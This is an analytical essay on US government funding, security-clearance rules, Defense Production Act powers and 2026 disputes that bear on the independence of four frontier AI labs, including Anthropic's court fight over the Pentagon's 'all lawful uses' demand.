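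A government taking a stake in an AI lab would face the same choice between income and control. A 5 percent holding of non-voting shares in OpenAI would be an investment, like Norway's in Alphabet, while a single golden share with a veto over releasing new models would give the government serious power over the company. Sanders's 50 percent stake could bring either enormous income or actual control, depending on its voting rights.

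Who would hold the shares also matters. Trump spoke of giving equity to citizens. If each American received a few shares and could sell them, the lab would have a great many private owners. If a public fund held the shares and paid out the dividends, as Alaska's oil fund does, the state would be a part owner of the lab, and officials would decide how to vote them.

Talk of a federal stake does not appear to have produced one in any of the four labs by early December 2026. Investors still have some reason to take the idea seriously, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

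### What the Pentagon's awards were worth

The best-known government contracts with the labs are four Defense Department awards from 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The department announced OpenAI's in June and the other three, to Anthropic, Google and xAI, in July. The companies were to develop prototypes of advanced AI for national security, both for fighting wars and for running the department.

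The $200 million was a ceiling on what the department could spend under each agreement. According to the public notice of OpenAI's award, the department committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. News reports that the labs had "won $200 million" therefore gave the maximum, and the actual payments may have been much smaller.

Even the ceiling soon looked small next to the labs' other income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, which is $5.6 billion at an annual rate. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within one year, that would have been

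200 ÷ 5,600 = 3.6 percent

of Anthropic's revenue. A year later quarterly revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and the same payment would have been

200 ÷ 68,000 = 0.3 percent.

The Pentagon would have had to raise its payment to about $2.4 billion to keep its share at 3.6 percent, and government budgets rarely grow that fast.

The other labs' figures are similar. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion, and $200 million is 1.5 percent of that. Alphabet took in about $400 billion, so its award was worth at most 0.05 percent of its revenue. The government could cancel all four agreements without putting any of these companies in financial trouble, whereas canceling the Martin Company's missile contracts would certainly have put it in trouble.

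Private investors provide far larger sums. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News. The full Pentagon award to xAI would be less than 0.3 percent of that.

### Government money that the accounts miss

The Pentagon awards are only part of what the government buys, but Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is rough evidence that the government as a whole was not a major customer. According to Nolan, Trump said in February that all federal agencies had been told to stop using the company's technology, after a disagreement over military uses. Revenue still rose from a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*) to about $17 billion in the third.

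This evidence is indirect, because some agencies may have kept using Claude while the courts considered the dispute, and fast growth elsewhere can hide a loss of several hundred million dollars. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic depends on government money.

The government can still affect revenue it does not provide. Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes toward it could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that private customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A bank that sees Anthropic fighting the Pentagon may buy from Google instead, and a measure of revenue from the government would not include the Pentagon's influence on that decision.

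Searching contract records for a lab's name can also miss sales made through other companies. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. The provider bills the customer, collects the payment and passes on what is left after its fee. If a federal agency uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, a contract database may list a payment to Amazon but not how much of it reached Anthropic. Agencies also buy software through resellers and as part of larger systems from firms such as Palantir.

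Prices can also understate how much the government relies on a lab. In August and September 2025 all four companies agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, to offer agencies their chatbots for $1 or less. The labs presumably hoped that officials would get used to the products and later pay full price. At that price, an entire department could come to rely on a lab while contributing less to its revenue than one private subscriber.

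### xAI or SpaceX?

SpaceX is the only one of the four companies for which a clear percentage of revenue from government is available. The US government provided 20.9 percent of its revenue in 2025, down from 24.2 percent in 2024 and 25.2 percent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). No other customer accounted for more than a tenth of revenue. The government's 2025 share was about $3.9 billion of the $18.7 billion total.

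The federal government provides one-fifth of SpaceX's revenue, a figure that covers the whole company and not just xAI. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) lists NASA, the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and some intelligence agencies as the main federal customers. They buy rocket launches, spacecraft and satellites as well as AI products.

The government's 20.9 percent share of revenue is for the combined company, because SpaceX recalculated its past accounts as if xAI and the social network X had always belonged to it. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out that the share would probably be higher without them. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), the AI segment, which includes X's advertising and subscriptions, brought in $3.2 billion in 2025. If nearly all the federal money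 went to the rest of the company, the government provided about 25 percent of the revenue from rockets and satellites.

The full $200 million Pentagon award would have equaled about 6 percent of the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The segment spent roughly $3 for every dollar it earned, so the award would have covered only about 2 percent of its operating costs. Other federal purchases would raise these figures, and a smaller payment under the award would lower them. The company can therefore appear to get 25, 21 or 6 percent of its revenue from the government, depending on which parts of the company one counts.

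SpaceX's sources of revenue changed again in 2026. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports total third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, more than double the year before. AI revenue rose to $7.56 billion from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). If federal agencies had kept spending at their 2025 rate, their share of SpaceX's revenue would have dropped to about 7 percent.

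Much of the new AI revenue seems to come from other technology companies. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to leases of computing power, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, the Grok chatbot, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Augment mentions a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that amount for the whole quarter, it provided about half of the segment's revenue, which would make a rival lab a much bigger customer of xAI than the Pentagon is. SpaceX's filing does not identify its AI customers by industry, so the share of revenue from technology companies remains uncertain.

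SpaceX also said in its October filing that it is considering a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. Tesla's revenue in 2025 was about $95 billion, very little of it from federal agencies, so the government's share of the combined company's revenue that year would have been between 3 and 4 percent. The merger would make xAI's parent look much more private, even though it wouldn't end any government contracts.

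Whether to measure government funding at the parent company or at the lab depends on whose behavior one wants to explain. The government can press xAI to change how Grok answers questions by threatening SpaceX's launch contracts as well as xAI's own, because Musk controls both. The parent's figure is better for judging that kind of pressure. The lab's own sales are more relevant to whether government customers influence what xAI's engineers build from day to day, since a NASA rocket launch gives those engineers no reason to redesign a chatbot.

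The state also depends on the parent. The government bought about a fifth of what SpaceX sold, but Washington Technology reports that SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch program in 2025, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. SpaceX also seems freer to put other work first than Martin was with the Air Force in 1958. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reports that the company warned investors it might put its plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work.

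The contract terms give SpaceX further independence. Phillips describes its launch deals as fixed-price, with payments at agreed milestones. SpaceX keeps the savings if a launch costs less than expected and bears the loss if it costs more. A contractor that is reimbursed for its costs must let government auditors examine them. In Bozeman's terms, SpaceX retains more economic authority than a traditional weapons maker would with the same percentage of government revenue.

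Google DeepMind is simpler to classify from these records, but the result is less informative. Alphabet doesn't report the lab's revenue as a separate business. The lab's British company has recorded most of its income from research for other parts of Alphabet, its owner. Any government money reaches the lab after Google has sold a product that contains its work.

### Who owns the computers

Compute is the labs' largest expense, and they differ in how much of it they own. Google designs its own AI chips and owns most of the data centers where it runs them. xAI built its Colossus data centers in and around Memphis, and SpaceX's AI segment spent $16.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Oracle supplies OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built a complex in Indiana for Anthropic.

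*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, four thousand times the ceiling of its Pentagon award. Some of the companies it has these deals with are among its largest shareholders. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If depending on another organization reduces a lab's autonomy, Anthropic has given up far more autonomy to cloud companies than to the US government.

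The federal government does not own the leading commercial clusters. Its supercomputers, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, serve mainly science and nuclear weapons work. But the companies that build clusters need several things that public bodies supply or control.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and the power plants to run them. The sites include Paducah, Kentucky, where the privatized US Enrichment Corporation used to enrich uranium, and Oak Ridge.

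xAI's first Memphis data center needed more electricity than the city's utility could promise without approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation. The authority's board approved 150 megawatts in November 2024.

xAI also ran gas turbines at the site, which required an air permit. The county health department granted it in July 2025. That same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to look for ways to support them with loans, grants or tax incentives.

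In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for its Genesis Mission. The program is meant to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' data and computers.

**Chip licenses.** An American lab can use Nvidia's chips in Texas without a federal license, but it needs the government's cooperation to use them in many other countries. OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, for example, depends on the Commerce Department letting the chips leave the United States.

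### Does this help count as public funding?

Fannie Mae raised the same difficulty for Perry and Rainey's typology, because the government supported the company with a promise instead of a payment. A workable rule is to count help as funding only to the extent that it saves a company money compared with buying the same thing on the market.

By this rule, the Memphis electricity is not public funding if xAI pays full price for it, even though a public body generates it. Federal land that a company rents at the going rate is not public funding either. If comparable private land rents for $15 million a year and the Energy Department charges $10 million, the lab's developer gets $5 million a year in public funding. Likewise, a loan guarantee that lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point is worth $100 million a year, even if the government never pays anything out.

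This rule rightly excludes permits and export licenses from funding. A county air permit may be very valuable to a company, but no public money changes hands when the county issues it. The power to grant permits and licenses belongs under political authority, and counting it as funding too would record the same influence twice.

Tax exemptions are probably the largest item that does count. Many states exempt the equipment in big data centers from sales tax, and Indiana, where Amazon built its complex for Anthropic, grants these exemptions for up to 50 years. If half of the $16.4 billion that SpaceX's AI segment invested in one quarter went to equipment that would otherwise have carried a 7 percent sales tax, an exemption would save the company about $575 million, nearly three times the ceiling of the Pentagon award.

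The sales tax exemption is public money with very loose conditions. Any company that builds a large enough data center can usually claim it, whatever the computers will be used for. A tax break open to everyone gives officials little hold over any one lab, much as a general safety law does. Treating the exemption as evidence of public control therefore seems to make the labs look far more public than they are.

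xAI benefits from a tax break on a data center that its parent builds. Anthropic benefits from Amazon's data center tax breaks only if Amazon passes on the saving in lower rents, and no public document shows whether it does. If two labs used identical, equally subsidized buildings but only one owned its building, only that lab would appear in the records as a beneficiary.

State help with compute raises the labs' funding scores, but nobody can yet calculate by how much. The help is probably worth more than the Pentagon pays them and much less than they get from customers and investors.

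### Where the four labs stand

The table shows who owned and funded each lab in early December 2026. The funding column omits tax exemptions and cheap land or credit because figures were unavailable.

| Lab | Ownership and control | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, with no known federal stake. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. | Low. The Pentagon award was worth at most about 1.5% of 2025 revenue. |
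| Anthropic | Private, with no known federal stake. The founders hold 50.1% of general votes, and a trust chooses some directors. | Very low. The same award would be at most 0.3% of current revenue, and the president told agencies in February to stop using its products. |
| Google DeepMind | Private. Alphabet owns all of it, and Alphabet's two founders have just over half the votes. | No separate figure for the lab. For Alphabet, the award was at most 0.05% of revenue, and other federal sales add to that. |
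| xAI | Private. It is part of SpaceX, where Musk has about 82% of the votes. | Unknown for the lab, but probably well below its parent's. For SpaceX, 20.9% of revenue in 2025, and probably less in 2026. |

In Perry and Rainey's scheme, all four companies have private owners and mainly private funding. SpaceX relies most on government contracts, getting about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies. To match that share, Anthropic would need to get about $14 billion of its current annual revenue from federal agencies, which is 71 times the maximum the Pentagon agreed to pay it in 2025.

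## Laws and security rules: how the state can direct a lab it does not own

Federal agencies provide so little of the labs' income that officials gain little influence by threatening to stop buying. But officials also decide who may see state secrets, and the law lets them require companies to fill government orders before other customers' and to hand over information. Sometimes officials simply ask a lab to do what they want. Some of these methods apply to a whole company and others to a single project, and labs can avoid some much more easily than others.

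### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it and shows that it needs classified information for a contract or a bid. The rules are in a federal regulation, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon and more than 30 other agencies.

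Once it has a sponsor, the company goes through four main steps.

1. It sends DCSA its legal papers, a list of its directors and top managers, and a form about its foreign ties.
2. DCSA checks that the company is organized under American law, has premises in the United States and has a record of obeying the law.
3. Investigators vet the people who matter most for security. These are the chair of the board, the most senior manager, a facility security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. All of them must be US citizens with personal clearances as high as the company's own.
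4. The company signs a security agreement with the government, and DCSA clears it for Confidential, Secret or Top Secret information. It needs a further approval to keep classified material on its own premises.

The company then has to train its cleared staff and run a program to detect insiders who might leak. It must tell DCSA about suspicious approaches, worrying behavior by cleared employees, and changes in its owners or directors. Government inspectors review its security, and officials must approve any computer system before it handles classified data. If the company fails to fix a serious problem, DCSA can bar it from new classified contracts or withdraw the clearance.

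To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason, known as a "need to know". A lab's chief executive could therefore be cleared for Top Secret and still have no right to learn what an agency does with the lab's model. These rules would be awkward for companies that rely on their own staff to catch misuse, because a safety researcher without a clearance couldn't examine a classified use of the model, however well they knew its flaws.

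Directors other than the chair can serve without a security clearance if the board formally excludes them from classified information. If Anthropic excluded the directors its trust elects, for example, those directors would still share responsibility for classified work but could not inspect it.

The clearance covers a legal entity, which may be only part of the firm. A lab can put its classified work in a subsidiary, and the parent can formally exclude itself from access to the secrets instead of getting its own clearance. Under the standard security agreement, either side can end the arrangement with 30 days' notice, although the company's duties last as long as it holds classified material. Its employees' promises of secrecy last even longer, so an engineer who learned a classified technique could not use it in a commercial model after the lab gave up its clearance.

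### Foreign owners and proxy agreements

The form about foreign ties matters to AI labs because they raise money and sell subscriptions worldwide. A company must disclose whether foreigners own 5 percent or more of any class of its shares and whether they can choose directors. It must also disclose whether it gets at least 5 percent of its revenue from one foreign source or 30 percent from all foreign sources. A successful chatbot company could easily pass 30 percent.

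Passing it does not disqualify the company. DCSA looks at the answers as a whole and decides whether the company is under "foreign ownership, control or influence". This means that a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work, even if it has never used that power. If the company is under foreign influence, DCSA requires one of several remedies, depending on how much power the foreign investor has.

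| Remedy | Foreign investor's position | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified work |
| Security control agreement | Can appoint a director but does not control the company | At least one outside director, approved by the government, joins the board |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Outside directors outnumber the owner's, and access to the most sensitive information is restricted |
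| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Government-approved citizens vote the owner's shares and run the company |

The proxy agreement is the strongest of these in common use. The foreign owner nominates at least three US citizens who have had no ties to it or to the American company. If the government approves them, they get clearances, become directors and cast the votes that go with the owner's shares. The owner keeps the shares, the profits and a say in a short list of decisions, such as selling or merging the company, mortgaging its assets or putting it into bankruptcy. It has no say in which products the company develops or whom it hires, and must follow government-approved procedures even to visit or email the company. The company must also be able to survive as a business without the owner's help.

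When the Italian group Finmeccanica, now called Leonardo, bought the American defense firm DRS Technologies in 2008, the most sensitive parts of DRS went under a proxy agreement. Finmeccanica's largest shareholder was the Italian state. The American government therefore let a company partly owned by a foreign government profit from secret American military work, as long as it gave up control of the people doing it.

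A proxy agreement is the clearest existing example of a state changing who runs a private company without buying any of it. The ownership test would classify the company the same way as before. On Bozeman's grid, however, the owner loses much of its economic authority, because it can no longer decide how its subsidiary uses capital from day to day. Political authority rises, because new board members need official approval.

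The Pentagon has a great deal of power over who manages the company but much less over what the company makes. It can reject a nominee, but the agreement does not let it tell the proxy holders to build a particular missile. The proxy holders have to protect classified information and are otherwise supposed to run a profitable business for the owner.

None of the four labs seems likely to need a proxy agreement. Foreign state funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but American founders, a foundation or Musk hold the decisive votes, so DCSA would probably require only a board resolution. If a Gulf fund asked for a board seat in return for financing a data center, the lab might need a security control agreement. A proxy agreement would be more likely if a foreign lab such as France's Mistral set up an American subsidiary to do Top Secret work.

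Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. Its owner is American, but its headquarters are in London and much of its staff is British. A British company cannot hold an American facility clearance. Foreigners cannot normally get personal clearances, though those with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to material below Top Secret. Google therefore has to do its classified work through an American unit, and DeepMind's British researchers may not be able to find out how agencies use the technology they invented.

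A proxy agreement binds only the subsidiary that does the classified work, and the foreign parent can get out of it by selling the subsidiary or giving up the classified contracts. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of federal agencies, is harder to avoid because it can review foreign investments in companies that do no classified work. In 2019 the committee got the Chinese company Kunlun to agree to sell the dating app Grindr, apparently because of concern about users' personal data. A lab could turn down every defense contract and still have to satisfy the committee about its foreign investors.

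### Which labs do classified work

The government publishes no register of cleared companies and forbids companies to advertise their clearances, so most of the public evidence comes from product announcements. These show where a model runs but not who holds a clearance, because a cleared cloud company can host a model on a secret network for a lab that has no clearance itself.

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2024 Anthropic made Claude available to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, on systems approved for Secret data. In June 2025 it announced a version of Claude for classified settings. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. OpenAI agreed in January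 2025 to put a model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the laboratory later moved to a classified network. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks and said that its own cleared engineers would be involved. Employees normally get clearances through a cleared employer, so OpenAI very likely has a facility clearance.

Google announced in 2025 that an isolated version of its cloud, which can run Gemini, had approval for Secret and Top Secret work. That approval went to Google's cloud business and isn't evidence that anyone at DeepMind has a clearance. xAI reportedly agreed in February 2026 to let the military use Grok on classified systems. Its parent, SpaceX, has launched spy satellites for years, which requires a clearance, but a parent's clearance does not automatically cover a subsidiary.

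These announcements omit most of what one would need to judge how much secrecy has changed the labs. For instance, they don't give the number of cleared employees, name the directors who have agreed not to see classified work, or show whether DCSA has required any lab to deal with foreign influence. A lab with five cleared engineers who help an agency install software is in a very different position from one whose best researchers spend half their time on secret projects, and outsiders can't yet tell which description fits.

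### The Defense Production Act

A company can stay out of classified work by declining the contract. But the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other orders.

An agency marks an order with a priority rating. A company that normally supplies the product must accept the order and, if necessary, delay other customers to deliver on time. Its suppliers must also give priority to the parts it needs. The Act protects the company from having to pay damages to the customers it delays. Anyone who willfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for an AI lab, so prison for its chief executive would be the more serious threat.

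Most priority orders under the Defense Production Act are routine, and the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year. In a better-known case, President Trump used the Act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. GM fulfilled its obligation by delivering 30,000 by early September.

An agency could order a lab to serve the military before its commercial customers when computing power is short. It could also send the order to a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so either could lose computing time to a government job without receiving an order itself.

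It is much less clear whether the Act could make a lab change its model. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that it has never sold a model without certain safeguards, and that its regular terms include limits on how customers use the model. The government could answer that the model is the same product with or without those safeguards, and that a supplier's policy preferences cannot override national defense. Neither argument is obviously wrong. Officials wrote these rules with goods like steel and aircraft parts in mind.

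The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden first applied it to frontier AI by using this power in an order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing especially powerful models. Until the department chose another threshold, this meant any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

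The Commerce Department began requiring such information in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Critics had argued that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies for defense, not to supervise software. No court ruled on this argument before the revocation.

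Biden's reporting demands applied to the whole company, whether or not it did military work, so a lab could not avoid them by moving that work into a subsidiary. But officials had no veto, and a lab could report an alarming test result and still release the model the next day. A priority order is narrower, since it covers one purchase and ends on delivery, but it requires the company to do something for the state beyond reporting information. A lab cannot simply opt out in either case, though it can go to court or wait for Congress to let the powers lapse, since most of the Act has to be renewed every few years.

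### The June 2026 order

Trump's order on frontier models, signed on June 2, 2026, relies on cooperation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The tests would measure how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks, and the NSA's director would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose other "trusted partners" to receive it early.

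Officials can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to those other partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before release, which is slightly wrong if the public gets the model later than the partners do. If a lab gives a model to selected banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, officials could have it from early August, nearly two months before the public.

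The order covers one model at a time. It rules out any reading that would authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models, and it sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. On paper, then, a lab can decline to join, or leave after joining.

Whether it can do so in practice is harder to establish, partly because the government has kept the framework secret. Officials finalized it in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. One of the few publicly known provisions is that the framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

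Just Security published a legal argument that the administration could not have created a mandatory system this way, because the order cites no statute that would support one and courts would quickly block any attempt to enforce it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* instead argues that the system is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion within a month of the order, citing government restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

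Both arguments can be right, because a lab might win in court and still have good reasons not to sue. It may need the Commerce Department to license chip exports, or another agency to approve a power connection. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and The Cairo Review says several AI executives reportedly believe officials expect early access. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has already "rejected or pulled back several models" out of public view. VandeHei does not name the models or the authority officials used, so it is unclear whether the developers could have refused.

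### The cryptography case

In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked companies to stop a line of research. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing unreleased models, and both companies told the government. VandeHei reports that at least three labs, including Google, told officials they were progressing much faster than expected. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

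The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement in which they announced no pause and mentioned no request for one. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

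The statement doesn't contradict the reports of a pause, since the companies never denied one and were withholding their methods and exact timelines. Two anonymous sources then told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei, writing at about the same time, thought it was unclear whether every lab had complied. Most likely, at least some of the labs did pause, and the companies had doubts about the pause.

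The NSA's legal power to require a lab to submit cryptographic results for review before publication is doubtful. Under the classification rules that President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A mathematical result that a private company finds with its own model and its own money does not clearly qualify. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons design data, which is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but has never passed a similar law for codes. When the NSA worried about academic cryptography around 1980, it ended up asking researchers to submit their papers voluntarily before publication.

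According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stronger rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography research and would give the agency the first look at any important result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Companies currently accept clearance requirements as a condition of government contracts. If the rules became binding, a lab would need clearances even for sensitive cryptography research done on its own computers for its own purposes, and it could not avoid the requirement by refusing to sell to the state.

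Such rules would cover only one field of a lab's research, but they would divide its staff. Many of the labs' cryptographers are foreigners, and one source warned that some could lose the right to see their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would carry on with the research. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months so far, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Sam Altman called code-breaking a special case and said the government was right to settle "who sees what when".

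The pause is only a request, so a lab could resume the work at any time. It would then have to deal with the NSA, which also decides which of its models are "covered" and may be one of its customers. The NSA depends on the labs too. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency, yet it received reports of these weaknesses from the companies it was asking to stop. If the labs had not reported them, the NSA might not have known what work to ask them to pause.

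## Two disputes of 2026: who decides how a model is used and released

At least some of the labs apparently paused their cryptography research when the NSA asked, so nobody learned whether the agency could have forced them to. Two conflicts between the government and Anthropic earlier in 2026 are better evidence of who has final authority, because the company publicly objected both times. The first began over what the military could do with Claude. In the second, the government restricted who could use a model that Anthropic had already released.

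### The argument over "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

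These two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to stop uses that broke the limits.

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

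Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Human analysts could study only a few of those people, but an AI system might compile a file on everyone, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent that.

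The government's main argument was that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Lockheed does not decide which targets an F-35 may bomb. Officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, while Amodei answers to a board. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it was objecting to the veto itself rather than to losing those two uses.

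There was also a practical worry that an officer under attack could not wait for a software vendor to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials who wanted an exception to one of the limits would have to call the company in real time. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

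The accountability argument is generally strong but weaker on surveillance, because requiring use to be "lawful" protects citizens only if legislators have already considered what the technology can do.

### The ultimatum and the designation

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

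Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's ability to run Claude as well as its government sales. Anthropic needed the data centers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military. Read literally, the order would have made each of them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers later gave the court a much narrower reading, under which military contractors could still use Claude in their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the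 law firm Wiley.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's instructions for an earlier version of the 2010 law described the risk as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In a four-page memo supporting the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

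### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin, who heard the other case in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing them, had given it no chance to respond, and had misused the 2010 law. The claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation turned out to be wrong, because the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other lab's, so their only remaining argument was that they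 could not trust the company.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the wider penalties: the president's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

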